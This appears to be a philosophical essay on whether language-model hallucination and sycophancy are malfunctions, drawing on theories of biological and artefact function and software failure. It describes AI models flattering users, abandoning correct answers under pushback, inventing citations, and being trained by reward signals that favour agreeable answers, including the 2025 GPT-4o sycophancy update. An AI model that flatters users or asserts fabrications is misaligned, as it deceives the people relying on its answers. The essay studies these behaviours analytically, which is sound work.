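# Do hallucination and sycophancy in language models count as malfunctions?

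## What are hallucination and sycophancy, and what does it mean to call them malfunctions?

Hallucination and sycophancy are common behaviours of large language models, the systems that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false or unsupported statement as fact. It is sycophantic when it agrees with, flatters or validates the user instead of giving accurate answers or sound advice. People usually call both behaviours defects. "Malfunction" is a stricter term, because a thing malfunctions only when it fails to perform a function it has, in conditions where it should perform it. Whether hallucination and sycophancy meet that definition depends on what a language model is for, which is not settled.

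An invented citation is an example of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, made by Kalai's employer OpenAI, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, with MIT and 2007. All three titles sound plausible for a machine learning dissertation, but none was right, and no model gave the correct year, 2001.

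*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second behaviour, sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answers that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", but gives no information about rice. GPT-4 then apologises, cites data from the FAO, the United Nations' food agency, and changes its answer to India.

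### What the two words cover

Researchers define hallucination in two ways that mostly overlap. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, while others include any statement that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. The definitions differ on lucky guesses. If a chatbot had guessed the right dissertation title, its statement would have been true but ungrounded, and so a hallucination only under the second definition.

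"Hallucination" also covers quite different errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model for the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the evidence was in the question. Specialists call this error intrinsic because it contradicts the user's prompt. The dissertation titles are extrinsic because they contradict facts about the outside world. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, also distinguishes factuality (being correct) from faithfulness (sticking to the source). For example, a summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful but not factual.

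A model can get a citation wrong by making up a paper that does not exist, or by naming a real paper but giving the wrong authors or year. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these as two separate failure modes. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a published surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references were made up. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online claims, complains in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless" as a term because people now apply it to any mistake a model makes.

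The term "sycophancy" is no better defined. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that one pair of researchers replaced it with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts the behaviour by what the model goes along with. The model may confirm a false claim (that Sydney is the capital of Australia), endorse a bad inference (that one failed exam could ruin the user's future) or feed an emotion (by telling an angry user that anyone would be that furious). Flattery seems to be separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praising the user and agreeing with a user's wrong claim as distinct behaviours, not as expressions of one underlying trait. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also counts omissions as sycophancy, such as leaving out a relevant caveat because raising it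 would be uncomfortable.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth and honest agreement from sycophancy, which it defines as requiring a cue from the user, a response that moves towards the cue, and harm to independent judgement. A model may also change its answer under pressure because it was uncertain about the first one, a possibility that *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) sets out to measure. To rule out such uncertainty, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options are reordered. Some of those answers still change when the prompt includes a wrong opinion.

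A good assistant should change its answer when the user supplies a relevant fact. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) presents deference to the user as one case of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to new text. When the user and an apparently reliable source conflicted, models in that study sided with the source more often. Training a model to stop deferring to users risks making it less responsive to the rest of its context.

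A single sentence can be both a hallucination and sycophantic. A sycophantic answer may be true, as Du and colleagues point out, since it is defined by its lean towards pleasing the user. GPT-4's sycophantic claim about India was also false, so it counts as a hallucination too.

### How a model gets its dispositions

Programmers do not write a chatbot's answers, or rules from which the answers follow. The behaviour comes out of training, which runs in stages.

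In *pretraining*, developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which continues a passage the way such passages tend to continue. Given the opening of a dissertation reference, it will produce a title, a university and a year, because those are what come next in references. Statisticians call this task density estimation, which means matching the probabilities with which different strings of words occur. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood but would fail completely at this task.

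A base model is a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Developers therefore continue with *post-training*. This usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which is more training of the same general kind, but on ideal answers to typical requests. Humans or existing models write these answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

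After that, the developers collect *preference data* by showing raters two or more answers to the same prompt and having them mark the better one. Asking people to rate every answer would take far too long, so the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers raters would prefer and score each answer. (Sharma and colleagues call it a preference model.) In the next step, *reinforcement learning*, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure changes the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The whole process, from collecting preferences to updating the parameters, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

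Companies vary the training method. AI systems now supply some of the preference judgements. OpenAI lists several reward signals that it weighs against one another: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave.

Training could give an assistant a disposition that nobody asked for. Suppose raters compare two replies to a doubtful user, one that apologises and one that politely stands by the original answer, and they prefer the apology slightly more than half the time. The reward model will score apologies a little higher, and reinforcement learning will then push the assistant towards apologising, even when it has made no mistake.

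### The argument that nothing has gone wrong

In its simplest form the argument has three premises.

1. A thing malfunctions only if it has a function and fails to perform it.
2. The function of a trained model is to do what training selected it to do.
3. Training selected confident guessing and agreeable answers.

It follows that a model which guesses confidently, or gives way to a mistaken user, is working.

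The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu reach much the same conclusion about hallucination in an Undark essay, *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). When ChatGPT claims that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, they write, it is "behaving exactly as it was designed to", because its designers built it to make up plausible responses and to guess when it lacks data. They object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it implies that some sensory or cognitive machinery has broken down. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucination to a more basic cause, an architecture that relates words to other words and has no access to the world they describe.

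Different evidence supports the third premise for each behaviour. For guessing, Kalai and colleagues point to how developers grade models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for saying "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model tuned to such tests should always guess. For agreement, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer human raters preferred. The raters also tended to prefer truthful answers.

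Hallucination and sycophancy are less alike than the argument makes them look. Under that grading scheme, the habit of guessing raises a model's overall score, but the wrong dissertation title gets no points. An agreeable wrong answer, however, can itself get a high score. So "the system is working" applies to the sycophantic answer itself, but in the case of hallucination it applies only to the habit of guessing.

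### The thought on the other side

People who ask an assistant for the title of a dissertation want the correct title, and the companies that sell assistants know that. On this view, an assistant's function is to answer questions and help with work, whatever its training rewarded, so the second premise picks the wrong function. An assistant that invents a reference has failed at its function, and if its training rewarded invention, something was wrong with the training.

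An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, can be cited both for and against calling sycophancy a malfunction. OpenAI released the update in April 2025, and it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it. In that sense the training worked, because it produced behaviour that scored well on the signals used. But OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the company called the launch the wrong decision, and Willison (2025) described the incident as "an AI personality bug".

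Both sides can accept every fact in that story, including what the reward signals favoured and what OpenAI wanted. They disagree about whether the reward signals or OpenAI's intentions determine the model's function.

### Four ways for things to go wrong

Much harm involves no malfunction. An electric kettle malfunctions if the switch that should cut the power at boiling point sticks and the water boils away. If a cat knocks the kettle off the worktop, that is an accident, and if someone boils milk in it and burns out the element, that is misuse. Steam from a working kettle can also loosen the wallpaper, which is a bad outcome but not a malfunction.

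The same divisions apply to a chatbot. A dropped connection may cut off an answer just before its warning, which is an accident. An accurate list of side effects may frighten a patient out of taking a drug he needs, which is a bad outcome even though the answer has no fault. Those who say that hallucination and sycophancy are the system working as designed are, in effect, classing them as bad outcomes of this second kind.

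Misuse is harder to separate from malfunction because the two can occur together. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 court decisions cited in one brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge sanctioned him for this, and said she had no objection to AI in legal research as such. His carelessness explains how the false citations reached a court, but it doesn't show whether the software malfunctioned when it generated them.

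In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) says that an artefact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function even though a competent operator is trying to use it for that function, in conditions its makers designed it for. By this definition, a computer is not malfunctioning just because a two-year-old cannot work it, nor is a car that will not start because its tank is empty.

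The dissertation question passes the first part of this test because it was a plain question from people who know how to use a chatbot. The second part is open to dispute. None of the three models searched the web, so perhaps they lacked what they needed to give an obscure title, like a car without petrol. But a car without petrol doesn't move, while a model that lacks a fact and produces one anyway is more like a fuel gauge that reads half full when the tank is empty. A driver would say that the gauge had malfunctioned. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek's model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

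Baker also withholds the word "malfunction" where the intended function is physically impossible, as with a perpetual motion machine. This exception does not clearly cover ChatGPT's invented title for the dissertation, since ChatGPT could have replied "I don't know." Cossio does report a mathematical proof that every computable language model must hallucinate, and concludes that hallucination is more than a bug. But the proof constructs, for any given model, a set of correct answers that the model must fail to match somewhere, so it shows only that no model can be right about everything.

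### Whose standard?

People often ask whether hallucination is a bug or a feature. In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called it a feature. He wrote that language models are "dream machines" and that people speak of hallucination only when a dream goes somewhere false. The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* reports him as saying, in roughly these words, that the model is then just doing what it always does. In the same post, as quoted in Neowin's *Bug or a feature?*, Karpathy grants that people really mean they do not want an *assistant* to hallucinate. His verdicts differ because the first is about a text generator and the second is about a product built on top of it. CASMI's *The Hallucination Problem*, from a centre at Northwestern University, considers only the text generator when it says that language models "are not built to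 be encyclopedias".

Calling something a bug means that a program departs from what it should do, which depends on a specification. Language models can be judged by several standards, and these can conflict. The invented dissertation title is quite good as a continuation of text, and on a test that gives no credit for abstaining, it scores no worse than declining to answer. But it is wrong as an answer to the person who asked. Similarly, the GPT-4o update did well with the users who tried it but fell well short of OpenAI's own Model Spec. The same output can therefore be a bug by one standard and a feature by another, and arguing over which it is has no meaning unless the standard is named.

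Naming a standard is not enough to settle whether something is malfunctioning, however, because not every standard reflects a thing's function. A burglar wants door locks he can open, but a lock that keeps him out is not malfunctioning. Someone who calls hallucination a malfunction by the user's standard, or denies that it is one by the standard of the training procedure, still has to explain why that standard determines what the model is for.

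## What must be true of a thing before it can malfunction?

A thing can malfunction only if it has a function. A stone has none, so it cannot malfunction. A thermostat with a seized switch controls the temperature of a room no better than a stone does, but if we call the thermostat faulty, we assume it still has a function that it cannot perform. A theory of function must explain how that is possible. Philosophers have looked for the source of functions in a thing's history, in its present role within a larger system, and in the intentions of the people who make and use it.

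In an ordinary wall thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as it warms. At 20°C it has bent far enough to open an electrical contact, which switches off the boiler. As the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the contact again. If the contacts melt together, the boiler runs day and night. Most people would say that the thermostat is malfunctioning, but not every theory of function implies that it is.

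### Functions that come from history

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his formula is that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. This separates functions from side effects. A thermostat clicks when it switches, but clicking is not its function because the click doesn't explain why someone installed it.

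By Wright's formula, the thermostat with melted contacts seems to have lost its function. The first clause requires that controlling the temperature be a consequence of the thermostat's being there, and this thermostat no longer controls the temperature. The second clause also counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip lets the current flow and persists because the current flows. By Wright's formula, conducting electricity is the function of his grip. Wright later conceded this point and required the effect to be a "virtue", which in the case of natural selection means an adaptive effect.

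Ruth Millikan's account starts from things that cannot do what they are for. As Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, puts it in rough outline, an item has F as a "proper function" if it meets one of two conditions:

1. It is a copy of earlier items that did F, thanks in part to the features it has copied, and it exists because they did F.
2. It is the product of something that itself has the function of bringing F about, and that normally does so by producing items of this sort.

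Hearts meet the first condition. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes for making hearts, and that is partly why hearts exist now. A diseased heart that cannot pump has the same ancestry as a healthy one and therefore the same function. The thermostat meets the condition in a similar way. Its manufacturer kept making the model because earlier ones controlled people's heating, and melting the contacts does not change that history.

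Some philosophers object to Millikan's definition of "function" because people knew the heart's function long before anyone had heard of natural selection. William Harvey, for example, described it in the seventeenth century. Millikan replies that she is not analysing what people have in mind when they use the word. Her definition resembles the chemist's statement that water is H₂O, which was true before anyone knew it.

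Millikan also accepts a consequence that many find absurd. If scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, the lump in its chest would beat like your heart but would have no function, because it would have no history. If it stopped, it would not be malfunctioning. She compares the double to fool's gold, which looks like gold but is a different substance.

Karen Neander's account, also from around 1990, ties function more closely to biology. In the definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Philosophers call this a selected effect. Later versions count only recent selection, since functions can lapse. An emu's wings descend from wings that flew, but selection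 stopped favouring them for flight long ago, so they aren't defective just because the emu stays on the ground.

A thermostat has no genes, so some philosophers extend the idea of selection to other processes that keep some things and discard others, such as learning by reward or the spread of ideas. The market for products may be another such process, since manufacturers copy the designs that sell and drop those that don't. Whether the training of a language model also counts is disputed.

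### Selection of a trait and selection for it

Selection preserves many features that it does not favour. For example, natural selection has preserved the heart's thumping along with its pumping. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrated the difference in 1984 with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of various sizes and several discs with holes in them. The holes get smaller towards the bottom, so only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, fall all the way through when a child shakes the tube. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because a small red ball would have fallen through just as easily.

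Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, builds this distinction into her theory. A trait's function has to be an effect that made a causal difference to whether the trait survived in competition with actual alternatives. The heart's thumping made no such difference, and neither did the thermostat's click, unless customers preferred thermostats that clicked.

The toy is an easy case because colour has no effect on what happens. In harder cases, two effects occur together and both matter. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with magnetic north, and in the bacteria's part of the ocean this leads them down to oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up into oxygen-rich water and die.

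It is not clear that the magnets have failed. They have if their function is to lead the bacteria away from oxygen, but not if it is to point to the local magnetic north. The history of selection fits both descriptions, because the magnets helped the bacteria avoid oxygen *by* pointing north. Giving the bacteria a second detector, such as a light sensor, would not remove the difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one could still describe the function as detecting "magnetic north or dim light".

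A lamp on the shelf below a thermostat can leave the room cold. The lamp warms the thermostat's metal strip, which opens the contact and turns off the heating. The thermostat has responded correctly to the temperature of its strip, but it has not kept the room warm. In ordinary houses the two temperatures go together, so we couldn't tell from a record of satisfied customers whether the thermostat is for responding to its strip or for keeping the room warm.

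One answer is that the thermostat's strip is for both responding to its own temperature and keeping the room at 20°C. Millikan holds that most biological traits have a series of functions, each of which helps to bring about the next. Similarly, the strip responds to its own temperature, which lets it control the boiler and so keep the room at 20°C. With the lamp underneath, it performs the early functions but not the last. This describes the case well, but "Did it perform its function?" may then have no single answer. The same difficulty would arise for a language model if training had rewarded answers that were both true and welcome to the user.

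### Functions that come from a present role

Robert Cummins proposed a different kind of function in 1975. Scientists often explain how a complex system does something by listing the simpler things its parts do. For Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the capacity scientists are trying to explain, regardless of the part's history. On this account, the function of clouds in the water cycle is to produce rain, although clouds do not exist for the sake of rain.

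A part's function in this sense depends on which capacity the investigator chooses. The thermostat contributes to the house's capacity to stay at 20°C, and its clicking contributes to the house's capacity to wake a light sleeper. Cummins knew that almost any effect would contribute to some capacity. He thought an analysis was interesting only to the extent that it explained a sophisticated capacity by parts that were much simpler and differently organised.

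On this account, the thermostat with melted contacts is not malfunctioning. It can no longer control the boiler, so it no longer has that function. Because it now contributes to the house's capacity to overheat, it has acquired a new function, which it performs reliably.

The thermostat's wiring diagram shows a contact that opens at 20°C, but the actual contact doesn't open. Using this mismatch to restore the verdict means relying on the designers' intentions, which Cummins had left out. As Millikan observes of the circuit diagram that comes with a washing machine, such a diagram shows how people designed or intended the machine to work.

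Those who prefer Cummins's approach have two replies. The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies says that biology can do without the idea of malfunction. Kroes (2012), in *Proper functions and technical artefact kinds*, reports Davies's view that people speak of malfunction because working specimens have led them to expect broken ones to work too. Others say that a part functions abnormally when its behavior is statistically unusual for its type. That seems right for one bad thermostat among thousands of good ones. But if a manufacturing error caused the contacts to melt in every thermostat in the country, none of them would be unusual, and the statistical view would wrongly imply that none was faulty.

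Causal-role functions are still useful for explaining how a thing works or how it came to fail, but the standard for judging that it has failed must come from somewhere else.

### Can selected functions fail?

Davies (2000) argues in *Malfunctions* that history-based theories have no advantage in explaining malfunction, although their supporters have long claimed this as the theories' great strength.

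Davies's argument depends on what makes a thing a member of a functional type. Dark wings might spread in a species of moth because they hide the moths from birds. If every wing in the species belongs to the type whose function is camouflage, then pale wings have that function too, although selection worked against them. If only dark wings belong, a pale wing is outside the type, so it is not a malfunctioning camouflage wing. Davies concludes that when past success defines a type, an item that lacks the successful property, whether it lost it through damage or never had it, is not a member and so has no function to fail at.

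Damage is the easier case to answer. The thermostat's contacts opened and closed correctly when it left the factory, so it belonged to the type then. To exclude it now, Davies must also assume that an item has to *keep* the successful property to remain a member. A supporter of selected functions has no reason to accept this, since the theory concerns how the item came to exist.

Defects present from the start are harder to account for. Suppose a factory worker fitted the metal strip backwards, so this thermostat never worked and never had the successful property. The defender needs a way to assign things to types that does not depend on what they can do, and descent provides one. Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest tracing a lineage through whatever mechanism does the copying and dividing it where selection for a given effect starts and stops. Every item in the stretch where that selection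 continues has the function. The thermostat with the backwards strip came from the same drawings and production line as the others, so it belongs with them. Similarly, Millikan says a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. But a pale moth's wing does not belong with the dark ones if it comes from a line of pale wings.

This reply seems to me the stronger side of the argument, but it leaves vague how bad a copy can be before it stops belonging to its type. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, notes that a television smashed into a thousand pieces can hardly count as a television any more. Most theories of types have a vague boundary of this kind. Kroes gives up the assumption that function alone decides what kind of thing an artefact is, because a malfunctioning television would then not be a television.

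### Functions that come from makers and users

The obvious source of an artefact's functions is what people intend it to do. On Baker's definition, which takes this view, an artefact malfunctions when (a) it fails to perform an intended function that is physically possible, and (b) a competent operator is trying to use it for that function in the conditions its designers made it for.

The thermostat meets both parts when the householder turns the dial down and the boiler keeps running. If the house is empty and the heating is off at the mains, the thermostat doesn't meet part (b), even though its contacts have melted. Toyoshima and Jansen distinguish these two cases in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*. A thing *has* a malfunction if it would fail when called on because it lacks the necessary disposition, and it *is malfunctioning* when the occasion arrives and it fails.

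Baker lists several sources of malfunction, including damage, poor materials and bad design. Her example of bad design is the Ford Pinto, a car whose petrol tank exploded in collisions. On this view, a thermostat built exactly to its design can still malfunction if the design is wrong. This is more contentious when the artefact is software.

An account based only on intentions makes functions too easy to acquire. A deranged designer may intend a heap of matchsticks to be a spacecraft, but De Ridder thinks it would be crazy to conclude that its function is spaceflight. Such an account also misses functions that nobody intended. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity, although no member of the group intends it to.

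Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas connect an artefact's functions to *use plans*, which are series of actions in which people handle the artefact to reach some goal. For a thermostat, the plan might be to mount it on an inside wall, set the dial and leave it alone. On their theory, as De Ridder sets it out, a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artefact, relative to a use plan, under three conditions. First, she must believe that the artefact has the relevant capacity when people follow the plan, and that this capacity helps the plan succeed. Second, she must be able to justify those beliefs, perhaps from tests or from what an engineer has told her. Third, the people who developed the plan must have chosen the artefact for that capacity and passed the plan on to others.

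The matchstick spacecraft fails the test of justification, but users can create functions by inventing their own plans. Suppose a gardener discovers that the thermostat can control a greenhouse heater, and tells her neighbours how to set it up. The thermostat now has a function relative to her plan, even if the manufacturer designed it only for dry living rooms. If the damp makes it stick, it has failed at that function. By Baker's definition, however, it has not malfunctioned, because the manufacturer did not design it for damp conditions.

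The theory of Houkes and Vermaas needs repair to deal with faults that the user knows about. If a joker secretly removes the microphone from a phone, the owner still has good reason to believe that the phone can carry her voice, so she can ascribe that function to it and the phone can fail to perform it. Once she discovers the joke, she no longer believes this, and she would have to stop saying that the phone is for making calls just when she wants to say that it is broken. De Ridder proposes that she need only believe that it has *or should have* the capacity. This amendment gives the right answer, but it relies heavily on the meaning of "should". De Ridder explains the word by what the designers told people the phone would do, and by the right of users in our society to rely on competent designers.

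Beth Preston accepts two kinds of function. In Artiga's summary, an artefact can have one function because people have kept reproducing it for a certain effect, and another because of the role it plays now. The thermostat with melted contacts fails to perform the function its history gives it, and it currently plays no role in keeping the room at 20°C. Artiga objects that this view gives a working hammer two functions, both of them driving nails.

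### The first of its kind

According to Artiga, most philosophers find it obvious that Gideon Sundback's first zip was for joining two pieces of cloth. This is a problem for theories that derive functions from past success, because the first zip had no predecessors. The problem is worse if the first example doesn't work. Sundback could have said of an early prototype that it was for joining cloth but did not yet do so. In 2013, newspapers reported a man's claim to have built a time machine. They doubted that the machine worked but did not question that it had a function.

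Millikan's second condition is meant for such cases. A designer's purpose has its own function, which is to get itself fulfilled, and an object made to fulfil that purpose inherits a function from it. So a can opener designed on a new principle is a can opener even if it opens nothing. Her example is Christopher Robin's brake, which he calls a very good brake that hasn't worked yet. Roloff gives the same answer in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* to critics who say that selection cannot account for new traits, and argues that they have overlooked this part of Millikan's theory.

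The table compares the thermostat with melted contacts and the first thermostat ever built, on the supposition that it never worked.

| Account | Source of the standard | Melted contacts | First thermostat, never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | The effect that explains why it is there | Unclear, since the effect has stopped | No clear function |
| Millikan | What its ancestors did, or the purpose behind it | Malfunction | Has a function and fails at it |
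| Selected effects, extended to products | What selection favoured | Malfunction | No function |
| Cummins | None | No function left to fail at | No function |
| Baker | What its designers intended | Malfunction, when someone tries to use it | Malfunction, if the task is physically possible |
| Houkes and Vermaas, as amended | A justified plan for using it | Malfunction | Has a function if there was good reason to expect it to work |
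| Preston | Its history of reproduction, or its present role | Fails at its historical function | No function |

Millikan's answer is close to Baker's, since on both accounts the designer's purpose gives the prototype its function. They can still disagree about products with a long history, such as, perhaps, electric bug zappers. People make zappers to reduce the number of mosquitoes, but Preston mentions evidence that they are not very good at it and may even increase the number nearby. Suppose that people keep buying them because the crackle is satisfying. Then the crackle keeps them in production, although nobody designed them for it. A zapper that crackles without reducing the number of mosquitoes fails to do what its makers intended, but it still does what its history of reproduction makes its function.

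Artiga responds to such tensions by requiring both elements in a paradigm case of artefact function. People must have reproduced the artefact partly because it had a certain effect, and someone with control over it must design, make or intend to use it for that effect. A case with only one of the two is marginal at best. This fits the bug zapper, but it doesn't settle whether the bug zapper is malfunctioning.

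### Why failing to perform is not enough

A thing can fail to perform its function without being defective. The usual biological example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs. Only a tiny fraction ever do so, as Kroes notes, citing Neander, but the rest are not all defective. Millikan makes the same point about mating displays, most of which may fail to attract a mate. These examples count against the view that a thing's function is what things of its type usually do.

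Often a thing fails because of its surroundings. If the boiler has run out of oil, the room stays cold even though the thermostat closes its contact. Millikan says such items may fail "through no abnormality of their own", because conditions that helped their ancestors succeed are missing.

It is hard to say which conditions count. For a mouse, Millikan uses the conditions in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them to survive. For artefacts, Baker uses the conditions the designers had in mind. The oil tank is an easy case on either view. Other definitions have problems. Defining the conditions as those in which the thing works properly would be circular. Average conditions can give the wrong answer, as Millikan shows by imagining that someone has thrown all mice but one into outer space. Average conditions for mice would then be those of outer space, where the remaining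 mouse's main disposition would be to explode. The best conditions are also unsuitable, because for a mouse they include a world without cats.

A missile with no fault can also miss. Suppose its designers say it will hit four times out of five, and a trained crew fires it at a target within range. It misses, and an inspection of the wreckage finds no fault. Taken literally, Baker's definition counts this as a malfunction, because the missile failed to hit its target in the conditions it was built for, with a competent crew. That seems too harsh, and Baker calls her definition an initial stab. One remedy is to describe the function as hitting four times out of five. A single miss is compatible with that, but a batch of missiles that hit only half the time would be faulty. When a device's success depends partly on chance, one result may therefore show very little about whether it has malfunctioned.

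An animal whose organs work properly can still make mistakes, as when a fish bites at a lure. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* argues that such mistakes are a distinct phenomenon and not just a kind of malfunction.

Calling something a malfunction usually has a practical point. According to Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, to call something a malfunctioning drill is to say that it has certain features that give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. The reason applies only to that use, so a burnt-out iron can still make a good paperweight. The reason is also not always decisive, since a bank robber may still use a jammed gun if he expects that waving it will be enough.

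The reason also has to come from the thing itself. Franssen recognises that a torch with flat batteries is useless as a light but is not malfunctioning. Likewise, the melted contacts give the householder a reason to replace the thermostat, but the empty tank gives her a reason to order oil. The missile's miss gives the crew no reason to reject the next one from the same batch. But a reason not to use something does not prove that the thing is malfunctioning. A cheap thermostat that lets the temperature drift by four degrees gives the householder a reason to buy a better one, even if it works as well as its makers said it would.

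## Can software malfunction, or only be badly designed?

A thermostat can work when it leaves the factory and fail years later when its contacts melt. A program doesn't wear out like this, and every copy of a given version contains the same instructions. If one copy misbehaves on a sound computer, the instructions were wrong from the start, in every copy. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) concludes that software, strictly speaking, cannot malfunction. On this view, what people call a software malfunction is either a hardware fault or a mistake in the program's design.

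This argument goes against a common way of talking. Some philosophers of psychiatry use software as their standard example of something that can go wrong while the hardware works. Fagerberg (2022) quotes Wakefield's remark that a software malfunction "need not be a physical hardware malfunction", which Wakefield offers as an analogy for mental disorders in a healthy brain. A language model is also software with identical copies, so if the argument is sound, an invented citation is never a malfunction of the particular copy that produced it.

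### From specification to running copy

The argument starts from the steps people follow to make things. The specification for a screwdriver is that it should turn screws. Its makers choose rotation as the function that will achieve this, and a design that delivers rotation, with a tip that fits the head of the screw. Then they build the screwdriver from suitable materials. Each step can go wrong. Hitting the screw would be the wrong function, a tip of the wrong shape would be a bad design, and glass would be the wrong material.

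Software has one more step, because someone has to write the design in a programming language. Floridi and colleagues use the example of a program that calculates factorials. The factorial of 3, for instance, is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The program's algorithm returns 1 if the number is 0, and otherwise multiplies the number by the factorial of the number below it. A programmer writes this in a language such as C, and a computer with enough memory runs it. If the algorithm added where it should multiply, the program would return 7 for the factorial of 3.

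A *type* is a kind of thing, such as a model of car, and a *token* is a particular example of it, such as the car in the drive. For software, Floridi and colleagues treat the compiled program (the program after translation into machine instructions) as the type, and each copy running on a computer as a token. Mistakes in the specification or the design belong to the type, so every token inherits them. A manufacturing mistake, however, can affect a single token, as when one screwdriver in a box has a cracked tip and the rest are fine.

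### Dysfunction and misfunction

A token *dysfunctions* when it performs its function less reliably or effectively than one may justifiably expect of tokens of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable, because it fails whenever the gap lines up with the flywheel. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective, because it leaves streaks. But a cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other cheap dart guns miss as often. Similarly, if every pen of a certain design writes badly, none of the pens is dysfunctional, because each writes as well as one can expect of that design.

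An artefact *misfunctions* when it performs its function but has an avoidable, undesirable side effect. Certain Olympus film cameras took good pictures but overheated when switched on and could burn the user. Floridi and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on how the camera performs its function, not as part of the function. Defining the function as taking pictures *without burning anyone* would make the overheating an ordinary failure of function, but they argue that the list of such conditions would never end, since a camera should also take pictures without smoke, foul smells or interference with other appliances.

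The camera had a defective circuit, but a type can misfunction without having a defective part. One model of gas oven cooked food properly but scorched the kitchen floor, because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield. The scorching came from the design, so repairing individual ovens would not have been enough.

A petrol car also has an undesirable side effect, air pollution, but few people would say that it is malfunctioning. Franssen's definition of malfunction does not separate the car from the oven, because both exhaust fumes and a scorched floor give people a reason not to use the thing. Requiring a *decisive* reason would exclude too much, since a car with a horrible squeal plainly has something wrong with it but may still be worth driving.

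For Floridi and colleagues, the difference is whether the effect is avoidable. Cars do not have to squeal and ovens do not have to scorch floors, since other cars and ovens don't, but an engine that burns petrol has to produce exhaust. An effect is avoidable only if there is an alternative that is about as useful and that people can have without extraordinary effort. Exhaust may therefore come to count as avoidable as clean cars become as cheap and convenient as petrol ones.

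In their definition, a type misfunctions if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Using tokens of the type typically produces a certain side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. There are, in principle, comparable types with the same function that do not produce the side effect.

For a single misfunctioning token, the comparison is with normal tokens of the same type.

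### Why no copy of a program can be the faulty one

A copy of a program could be dysfunctional only if it were less reliable than other copies for reasons unrelated to hardware, and no copy can be. If a scratch on a CD-ROM corrupts an instruction, the disc is at fault. If a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but types a plus sign, every copy adds them instead. The program passes a test with *x* = 2 and *y* = 2 and fails nearly all others, but no copy does worse than the rest. If the compiler mistranslates correct code, the fault lies in the compiler, which is itself software with a design.

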